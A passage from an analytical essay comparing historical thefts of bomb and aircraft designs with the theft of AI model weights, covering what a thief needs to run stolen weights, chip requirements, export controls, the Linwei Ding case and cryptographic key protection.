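Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees spied for Moscow, but together they passed about 10,000 pages of technical material. The two most important were Fuchs, a German refugee and Communist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Both men described the plutonium bomb and reported on ways of separating uranium. Russell McNutt supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and David Greenglass handed over a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism. Alan Nunn May, who worked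 in Canada, provided reactor data and 162 micrograms of uranium 235.

The bomb design was valuable because it solved a problem that Los Alamos had nearly failed to solve. An atomic bomb has to bring together enough uranium 235 or plutonium, quickly enough, for a runaway chain reaction. With uranium, firing one piece into another, as in a gun, is fast enough. Plutonium from a reactor gives off so many stray neutrons that the reaction would start before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. So Los Alamos surrounded a ball of plutonium with explosive charges, shaped to focus their blast inward and squeeze the plutonium until it was dense enough to explode. Its scientists were unsure that this method, called implosion, would work, which is one reason they tested it in New Mexico before it was used on Nagasaki.

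In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. Soviet engineers learned from it which production methods were worth trying. The report also described the gun design but left out implosion, so the Soviets got their information about implosion from spies.

Implosion also suited the Soviet Union's supply of uranium. The Western allies had tried to corner the world's high-grade ore, and the Soviet Union's own ore was poor. It was still good enough to fuel a reactor that makes plutonium, whereas separating uranium 235 from it would have cost more and taken longer. The stolen plutonium design therefore helped the Soviet Union get around much of the shortage the allies had created.

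#### Why two sources were better than one

A single set of documents might have been an FBI trick, but Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, so when their descriptions agreed, Soviet scientists could be fairly sure the design was genuine. This greatly reassured the scientists, who had reason to think Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed. A second independent source makes false information much less useful to the defender, who would have to plant the same lie on two people separately.

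Soviet scientists did not take the stolen documents on trust. The historian Michael Gordin describes them checking and rechecking the data and adapting it to their own conditions. They were right to be careful, since Fuchs had also given them a hydrogen bomb design that did not work.

### Where the four years went

Producing plutonium seems to have taken most of the time. The Soviet Union, which had just lost much of its industry to the war, had to find ore, purify uranium and graphite, build a large reactor, and then build a chemical plant to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel. Its first production reactor started up in June 1948. About a year later the country had enough plutonium for one bomb, and the test followed within three months. If the designers had been struggling to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb, there would probably have been a longer delay between producing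 the plutonium and testing the bomb.

Suppose a country produces its plutonium and designs its bomb at the same time, and that the plutonium takes *M* years and the design takes *D* years. The bomb is ready after whichever is longer, max(*M*, *D*). If *M* is four and the country could have worked out its own design in three years, stealing a design saves no time. If *M* is still four but its own design would have taken six years, stealing one saves two years.

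David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet project, estimated that the Soviet Union would have taken two or three years longer to build a bomb without espionage. Gordin thinks espionage may have saved no time because checking the stolen data took so long, though he agrees that the data removed much uncertainty. Holloway's figure is an informed guess, but it's more plausible than Gordin's view. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and the spies and the Smyth Report also helped with *M* by showing which ways of producing the material had worked.

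The two jobs can't be separated completely, because making plutonium takes skill as well as industrial plants. Plutonium was a new element, and Dennis counts the methods of purifying and machining it among the real secrets of the Manhattan Project. Soviet engineers who had American documents still had to learn how to use those methods. Some of the time that appears to have gone into construction was therefore spent learning, and nobody has worked out how much.

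### The argument from tacit knowledge

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi think the learning mattered a great deal. In a 1995 journal article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they argued that the physics of nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because it is in textbooks, but that the skills die with the people who have them unless someone younger learns them in time. If every country stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for two generations or so, a later government would have to reinvent much of the bomb, even with the old diagrams.

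They offered three kinds of evidence, starting with the history of Los Alamos itself. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the laboratory's first recruits five lectures that already contained the basic idea of the bomb. Edward Teller recalled that another physicist, Eugene Wigner, had advised him not to join because the job would be too easy. But Los Alamos needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

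This is good evidence that building a bomb takes much more than physics. It is weaker evidence that it takes tacit knowledge, since much engineering can be written down, and people across the Manhattan Project wrote down enough for spies to pass on about 10,000 pages.

The second kind of evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Weapons designers used computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a bomb would behave, but they insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment. Dennis reports that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War. Between 10 and 30 percent of American nuclear tests checked the programs rather than a particular weapon, and designers were often happy with a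 result within 25 percent of the prediction. Experts have an interest in claiming to be indispensable, particularly when governments are discussing a test ban, but the test figures suggest that the programs were unreliable on their own.

The third kind of evidence was the spread of the bomb to other countries. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that even the Soviet and British programs, which both began by trying to copy the American bomb, looked more like reinvention than copying. Dennis examined the same question using several cases, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

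#### Britain

Britain took longer to build an atomic bomb than the original Manhattan Project had, and its bomb was noticeably different, even though it should have had a large advantage over the Soviet Union. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs himself worked on the British bomb after the war, while Moscow had to work from his papers. But an American law of 1946 cut Britain off from further help. One difficulty was that the Americans had assembled parts of their weapon in flight, a wartime expedient that the British had trouble with. The British also feared that their bomb might arm itself.

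Dennis reads this as a sign of how hard it is to move skill from one place to another. But the case also counts against the theory that skill carried by people was the main obstacle. If it were, Britain, which had the experienced people, should have tested a bomb before the Soviet Union, which had the stolen papers. Britain did not test one until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Resources probably mattered more than experience. Stalin gave his scientists top priority and nearly unlimited labor, while Britain was building reactors and chemical plants on a peacetime budget.

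#### Livermore

In 1952 the United States set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Its staff were well trained and could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests were what Dennis calls "epic fizzles". One explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device remained standing.

The case is a flawed test of copying, as Dennis acknowledges, because Livermore's designers wanted weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos and used new materials and techniques. The fizzles show that access to documents did not give newcomers good judgment about an untried design. The same people could most likely have built a standard Los Alamos bomb from the drawings.

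#### Pakistan

Pakistan comes closest to a clean test of whether a shortage of material caused the delay. According to news reports, China gave it blueprints in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis concludes that the gift hardly sped up the Pakistani program, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. If Dennis is right, lack of material can't explain the delay.

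The evidence on Pakistan comes from press accounts of a secret program. Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998, but it may have been able to build one earlier, since governments can have political reasons to delay a test. Without a reliable date for Pakistan's first usable bomb, it's hard to say how much time the Chinese drawings saved.

Dennis gives tacit knowledge less weight than MacKenzie and Spinardi do. He thinks a program without it will fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but will eventually succeed if the government is determined. He calls the lack of it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper.

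### Objections to the argument

New nuclear states have had few failed first tests, which is surprising if skill is so hard to acquire from documents. The first tests of the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all worked, and the best-known disappointment is North Korea's in 2006. MacKenzie and Spinardi could answer that these countries had spent years practicing on explosives and components before they tested a whole bomb. That is fair, but it means that a competent state can acquire the skill fairly predictably, during time it would have to spend waiting for plutonium anyway.

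Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, a secret U.S. project in the 1960s that tested whether outsiders could design a nuclear bomb. Livermore hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and let them use only unclassified information. Within about three years, they produced a credible design for an implosion bomb. This suggests that someone who steals a bomb design could have worked it out himself. The physicists never had to build the bomb, however, so the experiment did not test the skills needed to cast explosives and machine plutonium.

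Another objection is that equipment comes to replace skills. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine. Dennis uses this example to argue that what counts as tacit knowledge changes over time. Something similar happened with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. The Berkeley laboratory that invented it had published many papers on how it worked, but in the 1930s even a leading physicist who wanted one brought in a graduate of that laboratory. Companies can now buy a more sophisticated accelerator for industrial use.

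MacKenzie and Spinardi answered this objection with the example of Iraq. In the 1980s Iraq was very successful at buying equipment for its nuclear program, but its engineers needed time to learn how to operate it. When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, they still had not solved all the problems of producing the material or designing the weapon. So a country that buys equipment needs less skill, but it still needs some. A government can also hire people who have the skill. Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers how to make fast detonators.

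The two sociologists conceded three further points. Later countries know roughly how hard the task is, because others have done it. They can also learn relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and ordinary weapons. And there may be simpler ways to make a crude bomb that works, as South Africa's short cuts showed to some extent. These points imply that the delay from missing skill, though real, was longest for the first few countries and has probably shrunk since.

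### From the B-29 to the stealth fighter

Aircraft offer a second test because their builders don't have to wait years for plutonium. If copying an aircraft is still slow, the delay must have another cause.

The Soviet Union's copy of the American B-29 bomber is the usual example of successful imitation. In 1944 three B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. Stalin ordered an exact copy the following year. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one aircraft apart and measured every piece, used another for flight training and kept the third for reference. The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949.

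Even with complete aircraft to examine, the engineers could not simply reproduce them. American aluminum sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimeters, so they had to choose the nearest thickness for each part and work out how this affected the aircraft's strength and weight. Soviet factories had to learn to make unfamiliar materials and instruments. Tupolev used a Soviet engine of similar power. Two years from order to first flight was still fast, and was possible because the Soviet Union already had an industry that built bombers.

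Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that nobody can copy a leading combat aircraft that way any more. They list Stalin's Soviet Union among the powers that once found imitation easy. In their account, it was easy because the copier's ordinary factories were good enough to make the new weapon and the knowledge behind it was simple enough for others to acquire. Both conditions have weakened as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. More parts can interfere with one another in more ways, and engineers find many of these problems only by building, testing and fixing.

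The knowledge is also spread among more people. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth fighter, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A single defector could take only a fraction of what such a group knows. Even Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, perhaps the most admired aircraft designer in the United States, thought the F-117 would never fly. Its shape was indeed poor aerodynamically, but it flew because software corrected its controls many times a second. That software drew on about twenty years of work by other people.

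The need for precision is another obstacle. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface could spoil a stealth aircraft's invisibility to radar. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but no Soviet milling machine was accurate enough to make them. Gilli and Gilli's account ends there, but in the early 1980s the Soviet Union got suitable machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls. This favors the other side of the argument, because the Soviet Union could buy a machine that replaced some of the missing skill, as with PCR.

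#### Germany's battleships and China's fighters

To test their theory, Gilli and Gilli compared two rising powers. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every older one obsolete. Germany had little access to British know-how and ignored much of the intelligence it did get, yet it matched the new ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets. German steel, chemical and instrument makers had most of the skills that a modern battleship required.

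China had the advantages that Germany lacked. Its hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs and blueprints of American stealth fighters. It recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies, and it obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior to that plane. Its sides, its rear and the small extra wings near its nose were too visible to radar.

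The engines were the worst problem. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and the one it intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. The aircraft went into service with weaker engines. In 2011, soon after the J-20 first flew, the US National Defense University's *Buy, Build, or Steal* had identified engines, avionics and systems integration as the likely obstacles.

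Gilli and Gilli's most striking evidence is about how hard it is for the United States to reproduce its own weapons. American production of the F-22 ended in 2011. Six years later, the Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of the cost of buying 194 aircraft. American weapons makers had similar trouble with Fogbank, a classified material used in some nuclear warheads. They had kept few records when they made it in the 1980s, and nearly everyone who knew the process had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. Some of the F-22 money would have gone on tools and suppliers, which any closed production line loses, but the Fogbank case closely matches what MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted.

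#### Replies and later evidence

The article started a long argument. Gilli and Gilli had named the political scientist Michael Horowitz among the scholars who thought weapons fairly easy to copy. He and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal, in an exchange published as *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Another critic, Robert Farley, objected that China may have been behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, that second place is worth little in stealth. A stealth aircraft has to hide from the best radar an enemy owns, so a small defect can cancel most of the benefit.

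Farley's point still holds in one respect despite the reply, because a country can gain a lot from theft without catching up. James Anderson, a former Pentagon official, said in an interview reported in The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) that spying had made China's J-20 fighter more advanced than it would otherwise have been. In the same article, the analyst Matt McInnis estimated that espionage and Russian help together had cut China's lag behind the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. These are rough impressions, but a reduction of that size would matter to any defense ministry.

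The length of the delay also depends on which start date is used. Gilli and Gilli date the J-20 program from the late 1990s, which means it took about twenty years to enter service, as long as the F-22. The Aviationist dates its development from 2006 or 2007, which shortens that to about ten years. By that count, China developed its fighter in about half the time the United States needed, which suggests that imitation was a considerable advantage.

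Events since 2019 have weakened the forecast more than the theory. China has put more than 300 J-20s into service, according to National Security Journal's *The J-20 “Mighty Dragon”*. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* reports that in 2026 the aircraft began entering service with the Chinese engine designed for it. By its specifications, that engine is more powerful than the F-22's, though it has yet to prove reliable. China therefore solved the problem that Gilli and Gilli considered its most glaring weakness, but this took nearly two decades from the first big theft of data, and by then the F-22 was more than twenty years old.

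### A secret that was mostly in print

The United States stayed ahead in stealth long after the basic idea was public, though stealth is sometimes cited as a triumph of secrecy. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published the relevant theory of how radio waves scatter in 1962. The Soviet Union made little use of it, and a Lockheed engineer later used a translation to calculate shapes for what became the F-117. American professors published further technical insights from the 1980s onward. Yet in 2019, thirty years after the B-2 first flew, Gilli and Gilli wrote that no other country had fielded a bomber like it.

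Rivals therefore knew that stealth existed and roughly why it worked, and China also had a wreck and many stolen files. They lacked the computing, the software, the coatings and the factories that could hold such fine tolerances. Secrecy about the details helped the Americans, and so did the false information they spread in the 1980s. But for most of this period the protection came from how hard the aircraft were to make, and it would have lasted for years even if spies had taken every document.

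A thief who steals a description of a weapon, or occasionally an example of one, still has to build his own. How long that takes depends on which materials, factories and trained people he lacks. The Soviet Union had a flying copy of the B-29 within two years because it began with three complete aircraft and an industry that knew how to build bombers. It needed four years to build an atomic bomb because it began with a description and very little plutonium. A stolen file of model weights is already the working product, so the thief's delay depends on what he needs to run it.

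## What does a thief need besides the file to use stolen weights?

To get answers from a stolen file of model weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture, software to run the model, chips with enough memory, and engineers who can make these work together. To use the model as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself, the thief also needs tools for it, such as an isolated computer where it can run code.

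RAND wrote in 2024 that someone who had the weights would face "only two prerequisites" for misusing the model: the architecture and the computing power for inference. That is still mostly accurate, though it leaves out some of the work required.

### What has to come with the weights

A thief can work out part of the model's architecture from the file, which stores the weights as arrays of numbers. The number and size of the arrays show how many layers the model has and how wide each layer is, but they don't fully show what the software does between one multiplication and the next. An engineer can fill that in from published papers if the design is standard, but may have to try out possibilities until the model's answers make sense if the design is new.

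A thief also needs the table that converts text into tokens and the exact format the developer used for conversations during training. In this format, special markers separate the user's words from the operator's instructions and from tool results. A model usually performs worse when it receives conversations in a different format.

These pieces are small, and a machine that serves customers needs access to all of them to answer requests. A thief who copies the weights from such a machine can therefore probably copy the other pieces too, but one who reaches only a backup may get just the weights.

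A thief running one copy for a few people would pay more per token than a company with enough customers to keep its machines busy, though a state would hardly care about the extra cost.

### Open-weight models as a natural experiment

There is no public record of a state trying to run a stolen model. But outsiders face much the same task whenever a developer publishes a model's weights, and they describe their experience in detail.

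Two early leaks give some evidence of what a thief needs to run stolen weights. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced LLaMA and began sharing it with approved researchers, someone posted the weights for anyone to download. Hobbyists were soon running a small version on laptops. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive confirmed the leak. RAND was referring to these two cases when it wrote that leading models had already leaked. Both models were small by current standards, so the leaks provide little evidence of how hard it is to run a very large one.

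Larger models followed quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and Microsoft offered the model on its cloud service within ten days.

A much harder test came in 2026, when Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* on July 16 and released the weights on July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about forty times as many as the largest LLaMA of 2023. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (Lü, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that K3 ranked fourth in the world on a common index of ability. K3 also has an unusual design, in which most layers keep a fixed-size running summary of the text so far, while an ordinary model keeps a record of every token.

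Outsiders had Kimi K3 running on the day its weights came out. vLLM is a free program that many companies use to run language models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for both Nvidia and AMD chips that day. vLLM later supported a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its release day too. Three American and European hosting companies offered K3 at once, according to Cailian Press' *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026). The companies behind the coding tools Cursor and Devin added K3 to their products, which suggests that the tools around an agent are fairly easy to attach to a new model.

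#### What went wrong

Getting K3 to run was much easier than getting it to run well. Operators save a lot of work by storing the results for text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. The usual method didn't work with K3's running summaries, because each new token overwrites them, so vLLM's engineers had to redesign that part of the program. They also found that one preparatory step was taking 870 microseconds when it could take only 34.

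Their largest gain in speed came from a second, much smaller model. It predicts the next few tokens, and K3 then checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. This raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, trained and published the smaller model.

Faults remained after the release. According to vLLM's operator guide, *Kimi K3*, the model sometimes requests a tool in a format that the accompanying software can't read, so operators should check each request and retry any that fail. On AMD chips, two settings could conflict over how the weights were arranged in memory, and K3 then produced corrupted output without any error message. The first-day AMD version also lacked fixes that some faster configurations needed.

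A thief would worry about silent corruption in his copy, since he can't ask the developer for help, but he could detect it by comparing the copy with a version sold to the public.

#### How much harder it would be for a thief

Moonshot's help made outsiders' work much easier. Five days before the release, vLLM (2026) said that Moonshot had already contributed code for storing K3's running summaries. The weights also came with a technical report and some of the software used in training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日*. A thief would have neither unless he stole them too. He also couldn't ask the public for help. After Moonshot published one of its routines, an independent programmer made it faster on an older Nvidia chip, and vLLM's engineers adapted his improvements for newer machines within a day.

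A thief also has some advantages over the hosting companies. They wanted a fast and cheap service for paying customers from the first day, whereas a spy agency could tolerate a slow one for months and assign far more engineers. A reasonable guess is that a capable state would need between a few days and a few months to get a stolen model running properly, depending on how much of the developer's software it took and how unusual the model's design was. Nothing in the record of open-weight models suggests a delay of years like those that followed the theft of bomb and aircraft designs.

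### How many chips does it take?

K3's size is public, so we can base an estimate on it. Suppose a stolen model is as large and stores its weights in the same way.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Most take up 4 bits each, or half a byte, and if all of them did, the file would be 1.4 terabytes. Some take up 16 bits, which brings the actual file to about 1.56 terabytes, according to *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model uses only 104 billion weights for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*. But the next token may need different ones, so all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory.

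Running one copy of the model takes at least (*W* + *K*) / *m* chips, where *W* is the size of the weights, *K* is the working memory for the conversations in progress, and *m* is the memory of one chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so eight of them have 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and some conversations. Eight of the older B200, at 192 gigabytes each, have just under 1.54 terabytes, slightly too little for the weights alone. This agrees with the vLLM project's experience that K3 barely fits on one eight-chip B300 machine and needs at least sixteen B200s. With 80-gigabyte chips, a common size a few years ago, a thief would need at least twenty just to hold the weights, and more to run conversations.

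One copy of the model can do a lot of work. At 370 tokens a second for a single user, it would produce about 32 million tokens a day, or roughly 24 million words.

Serving many users takes many copies of the model. vLLM's instructions describe sixteen-chip configurations that testers ran with up to 48 or 56 simultaneous sessions. At three sessions per chip, a thief would need a third as many chips as simultaneous sessions.

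| Use of the stolen model | Sessions at the same moment | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| A small team of spies or hackers | 48 | 16 |
| 10,000 agents working around the clock | 10,000 | about 3,300 |
| 100,000 agents working around the clock | 100,000 | about 33,000 |
| 10 million users, 1 percent of them active at the busiest moment | 100,000 | about 33,000 |
| 1 billion users, 1 percent of them active at the busiest moment | 10 million | about 3.3 million |

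The figures for ordinary users are probably too high, because the tests imitated agents, which work through very long texts, and a chip can handle more chats when they are short. But the most capable private models may be larger than K3, and their owners don't publish their sizes. The estimates could easily be off several-fold in either direction.

Even so, the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of about 200,000, far more than any plausible error. A thief with sixteen chips can use the model to find software flaws or plan a break-in, but replacing the owner's worldwide business would take more chips than all but a few companies could assemble.

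The smaller uses are also easier to hide. If a company suddenly offered millions of people a model that behaved just like a competitor's, the competitor could test it and would soon suspect a theft. The owner would have no way to test a single copy that an intelligence service ran in a locked building.

### What export controls can and can't do

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China can't stop it from running a stolen model, because one copy needs so few chips. Chinese-made chips could probably run one too. Cailian Press reported that Huawei and Alibaba announced support for K3 on their own chips the day it was released. This is weaker evidence that Chinese chips can run such a model cheaply, because a company can announce support for a model that runs slowly. Moving a model to different chips also takes some work. For Huawei's chips, vLLM's instructions link to a separate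 copy of K3 with weights converted to another number format.

Controls on chips limit how widely a thief can use a model. Moonshot owned K3's weights and knew better than anyone how to run them. Yet Yicai, which published Lü's article, reported on July 19, three days after Moonshot announced K3, that the company had stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power. If the model's own developer could not serve everyone who wanted to pay, a thief with the same access to chips could not either.

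China already has many chips running Chinese models, though, and each of them could run a stolen model instead. The stolen model might need more memory, but if it were much better than the one it replaced, the same chips would do more valuable work. A theft can therefore improve what China's chips produce even while export controls limit how many it has.

A government that restricts chip exports should also expect more attempts to steal model weights. Training a leading model takes far more chips than running a few copies, so a country that is short of chips gains more by stealing weights than a country with plenty. This is not a reason to drop the controls, because without them the thief would have more chips to run the stolen model on.

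### What the weights leave out

A stolen model becomes outdated as newer ones appear. To build the next model, a thief needs the methods and judgment that produced the stolen one, and the file contains only part of them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide these algorithmic insights into three kinds according to when developers use them. Some concern the main training run, such as a new design or a better way to select data. Others improve a model after that run, and the rest make a finished model faster or more useful. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Moonshot AI credited its new techniques with getting about 2.5 times as much ability from each unit of computing power as its previous generation of models did. A thief who took only K3's weights would have K3, but he would not automatically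 get the same gain when training his own model.

A thief would learn some of the developer's insights from the file itself, because it shows much of the model's structure. For example, the weights of Moonshot's K3 show that each of its expert layers has 896 small specialist networks. They show much less about how Moonshot kept the work evenly divided among those networks during training, and probably almost nothing about which data Moonshot threw away or which experiments failed.

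Learning what doesn't work is expensive. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excluded all earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The comparison is rough because hardware serves many projects, but it suggests that a company can spend far more on working out how to train a model than on the final training run.

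A developer can store weights only on servers, never on laptops. This is an early step in RAND's scale, and it removes many ways of stealing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that anyone could isolate know-how so completely. The experts they consulted thought even amateur attackers could get it through a company's employees. To protect know-how from the most capable states, a company might need to restrict researchers' travel, ban work from home and provide housing on site. Companies would find it hard to recruit under those rules.

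A country with the resources to apply stolen know-how would gain most by also stealing the weights, because it could use the model while developing the next one.

#### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, showed how easily technical know-how can leave a large AI company. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

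The documents Ding took described Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run large models. As far as the charges show, he did not take any weights. A thief who already had a model and needed to run it for millions of people would want this knowledge. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

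A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding was appealing as of October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). That month the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

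Since the August ruling, the Ding case no longer supports claims of Chinese state espionage against AI companies, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It is better evidence of how little skill such a theft can take. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called Ding's efforts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding got the documents out. It is unknown whether they would have worked as he promised. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, about three months after he downloaded them, and much of the material concerned chips that Google designs for its own use. A company without those chips would have had to adapt the ideas to other chips.

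### Can a stolen model supply the missing expertise?

Unlike a stolen bomb design, which could not help its new owners machine plutonium, a stolen AI model might help a thief with the skills he lacks, because writing and repairing software is among the things such models do best.

Moonshot's tests of K3 give some idea of how much help a thief could expect from an AI model. Lü reported that K3 worked alone for 24 hours on four of the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. It cut the running time of two by 55 and 74 percent, and reduced a third from 283.6 to 114.4 milliseconds. The tests covered an Nvidia chip and another vendor's chips, so the skill was not limited to one manufacturer. K3 also wrote a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip. This is much of the work that vLLM's engineers had to do by hand to make K3 run fast, and a thief would face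 the same work if he had to move a stolen model to Chinese chips.

A stolen model can't help with engineering until it is running, so the thief's own engineers would need to get a first version working, even if it were slow and wasteful. That is a small obstacle, because they could get advice from an open-weight model in the meantime. K3 itself is free to download, and its results on these tests matched those of Claude Fable 5, one of the leading private models of the time.

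AI models are less help to a thief with hardware. In 48 hours, K3 used free design software to design and check a 4-square-millimeter prototype chip for running AI models. The design used a 45-nanometer manufacturing process, which the industry first adopted in about 2007. Moonshot presented the chip as an early proof of concept. Even with a better design tool, a thief who is short of advanced chips still needs factories that can make them.

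A stolen model would help a thief most with the know-how for building the next model, which is the danger that *Situational Awareness* warns of. A model that can do AI research could read the published literature, propose explanations for how its own design works and write the code to test them. But those tests would involve training experiments, which use a great many chips. A state with a limited supply of chips would have to choose between running more copies of the stolen model and running more of the experiments those copies design.

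## How have other copyable secrets in daily use fared?

A thief who copies a file of model weights gets a working product. Bombs and aircraft took years to build from stolen designs, so they are poor guides to what the theft of weights would mean. Banks' cryptographic keys, intelligence agencies' hacking tools and technology companies' source code are much closer comparisons. Everyone knows these secrets exist, anyone with access can copy them perfectly, and their owners use them every day.

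### Why cryptographic keys are the best case for optimism

A cryptographic key is a number that a computer uses to encrypt, decrypt or sign data. Signing a message means attaching a value that only the key's holder could have calculated and that others can check. Bank cards, phones and websites use keys constantly while exposed to people who want to steal them, and most of the time nobody does. If developers could protect weights as well as careful companies protect keys, there would be good reason to think weights could stay secret.

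In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in France, published a set of rules for military ciphers. He wrote that a cipher system should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands, and that its users should be able to change the key whenever they like. The modern version, called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is to assume that the enemy knows everything except the key. An army that gives cipher machines to thousands of units will lose some of them. Since it can't redesign the machine after each loss, it changes the key instead, which it can do overnight.

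A cipher can follow the principle and still be weak. The Germans expected to lose some Enigma machines and relied on the daily settings, but they overestimated how hard those settings were to recover. Still, designers who follow the principle can publish their methods and let strangers attack them, which gives them a better chance of finding weaknesses before an enemy does. If the method is sound, the thief can only guess the key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

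An AI developer can follow only half of Kerckhoffs's advice. It could assume that everything except the weights is already stolen and concentrate on protecting that one file, but it has no quick way to change the weights after a theft.

#### Using a key without reading it

A *hardware security module* is a sealed device that uses a key on request without letting anyone read the key out. It generates the key internally from a physical source of randomness. When a server needs a signature, it sends the module a message and gets the signature back. The module has no command for sending out the unencrypted key. If someone drills into the case, sensors detect it and the module erases its memory. For a backup, the module encrypts the key so that only another authorized module can load it. The chip on a bank card is a smaller, cheaper device of the same kind.

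A module doesn't stop an intruder from misusing the key. If he takes over a server that is allowed to request signatures, he can request as many as he wants. But his requests go through the owner's equipment, which can log and limit them, and he can't take the key with him when the owner removes his access.

Keys have other advantages. They are short, so they fit easily in a small sealed device, and no person needs to read them. A company can give each customer a different key, so a thief who gets one can harm only that customer. It can also replace keys often. If it replaces a key every *T* days and a thief steals the key at a random moment, the thief can use it for *T*/2 days on average, or about two weeks with monthly replacement.

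Most of these protections depend on people applying them consistently for years, and two well-documented thefts show what happens when a company doesn't.

### The theft of RSA's login secrets

The security company RSA sold a small device called a SecurID token that displayed a new login code every minute or so. Each token contained its own secret number, called a seed, and calculated the code from the seed and the time. An employer's server had a copy of the seed, did the same calculation and checked that the codes matched. A thief who knew an employee's password still couldn't log in without the token.

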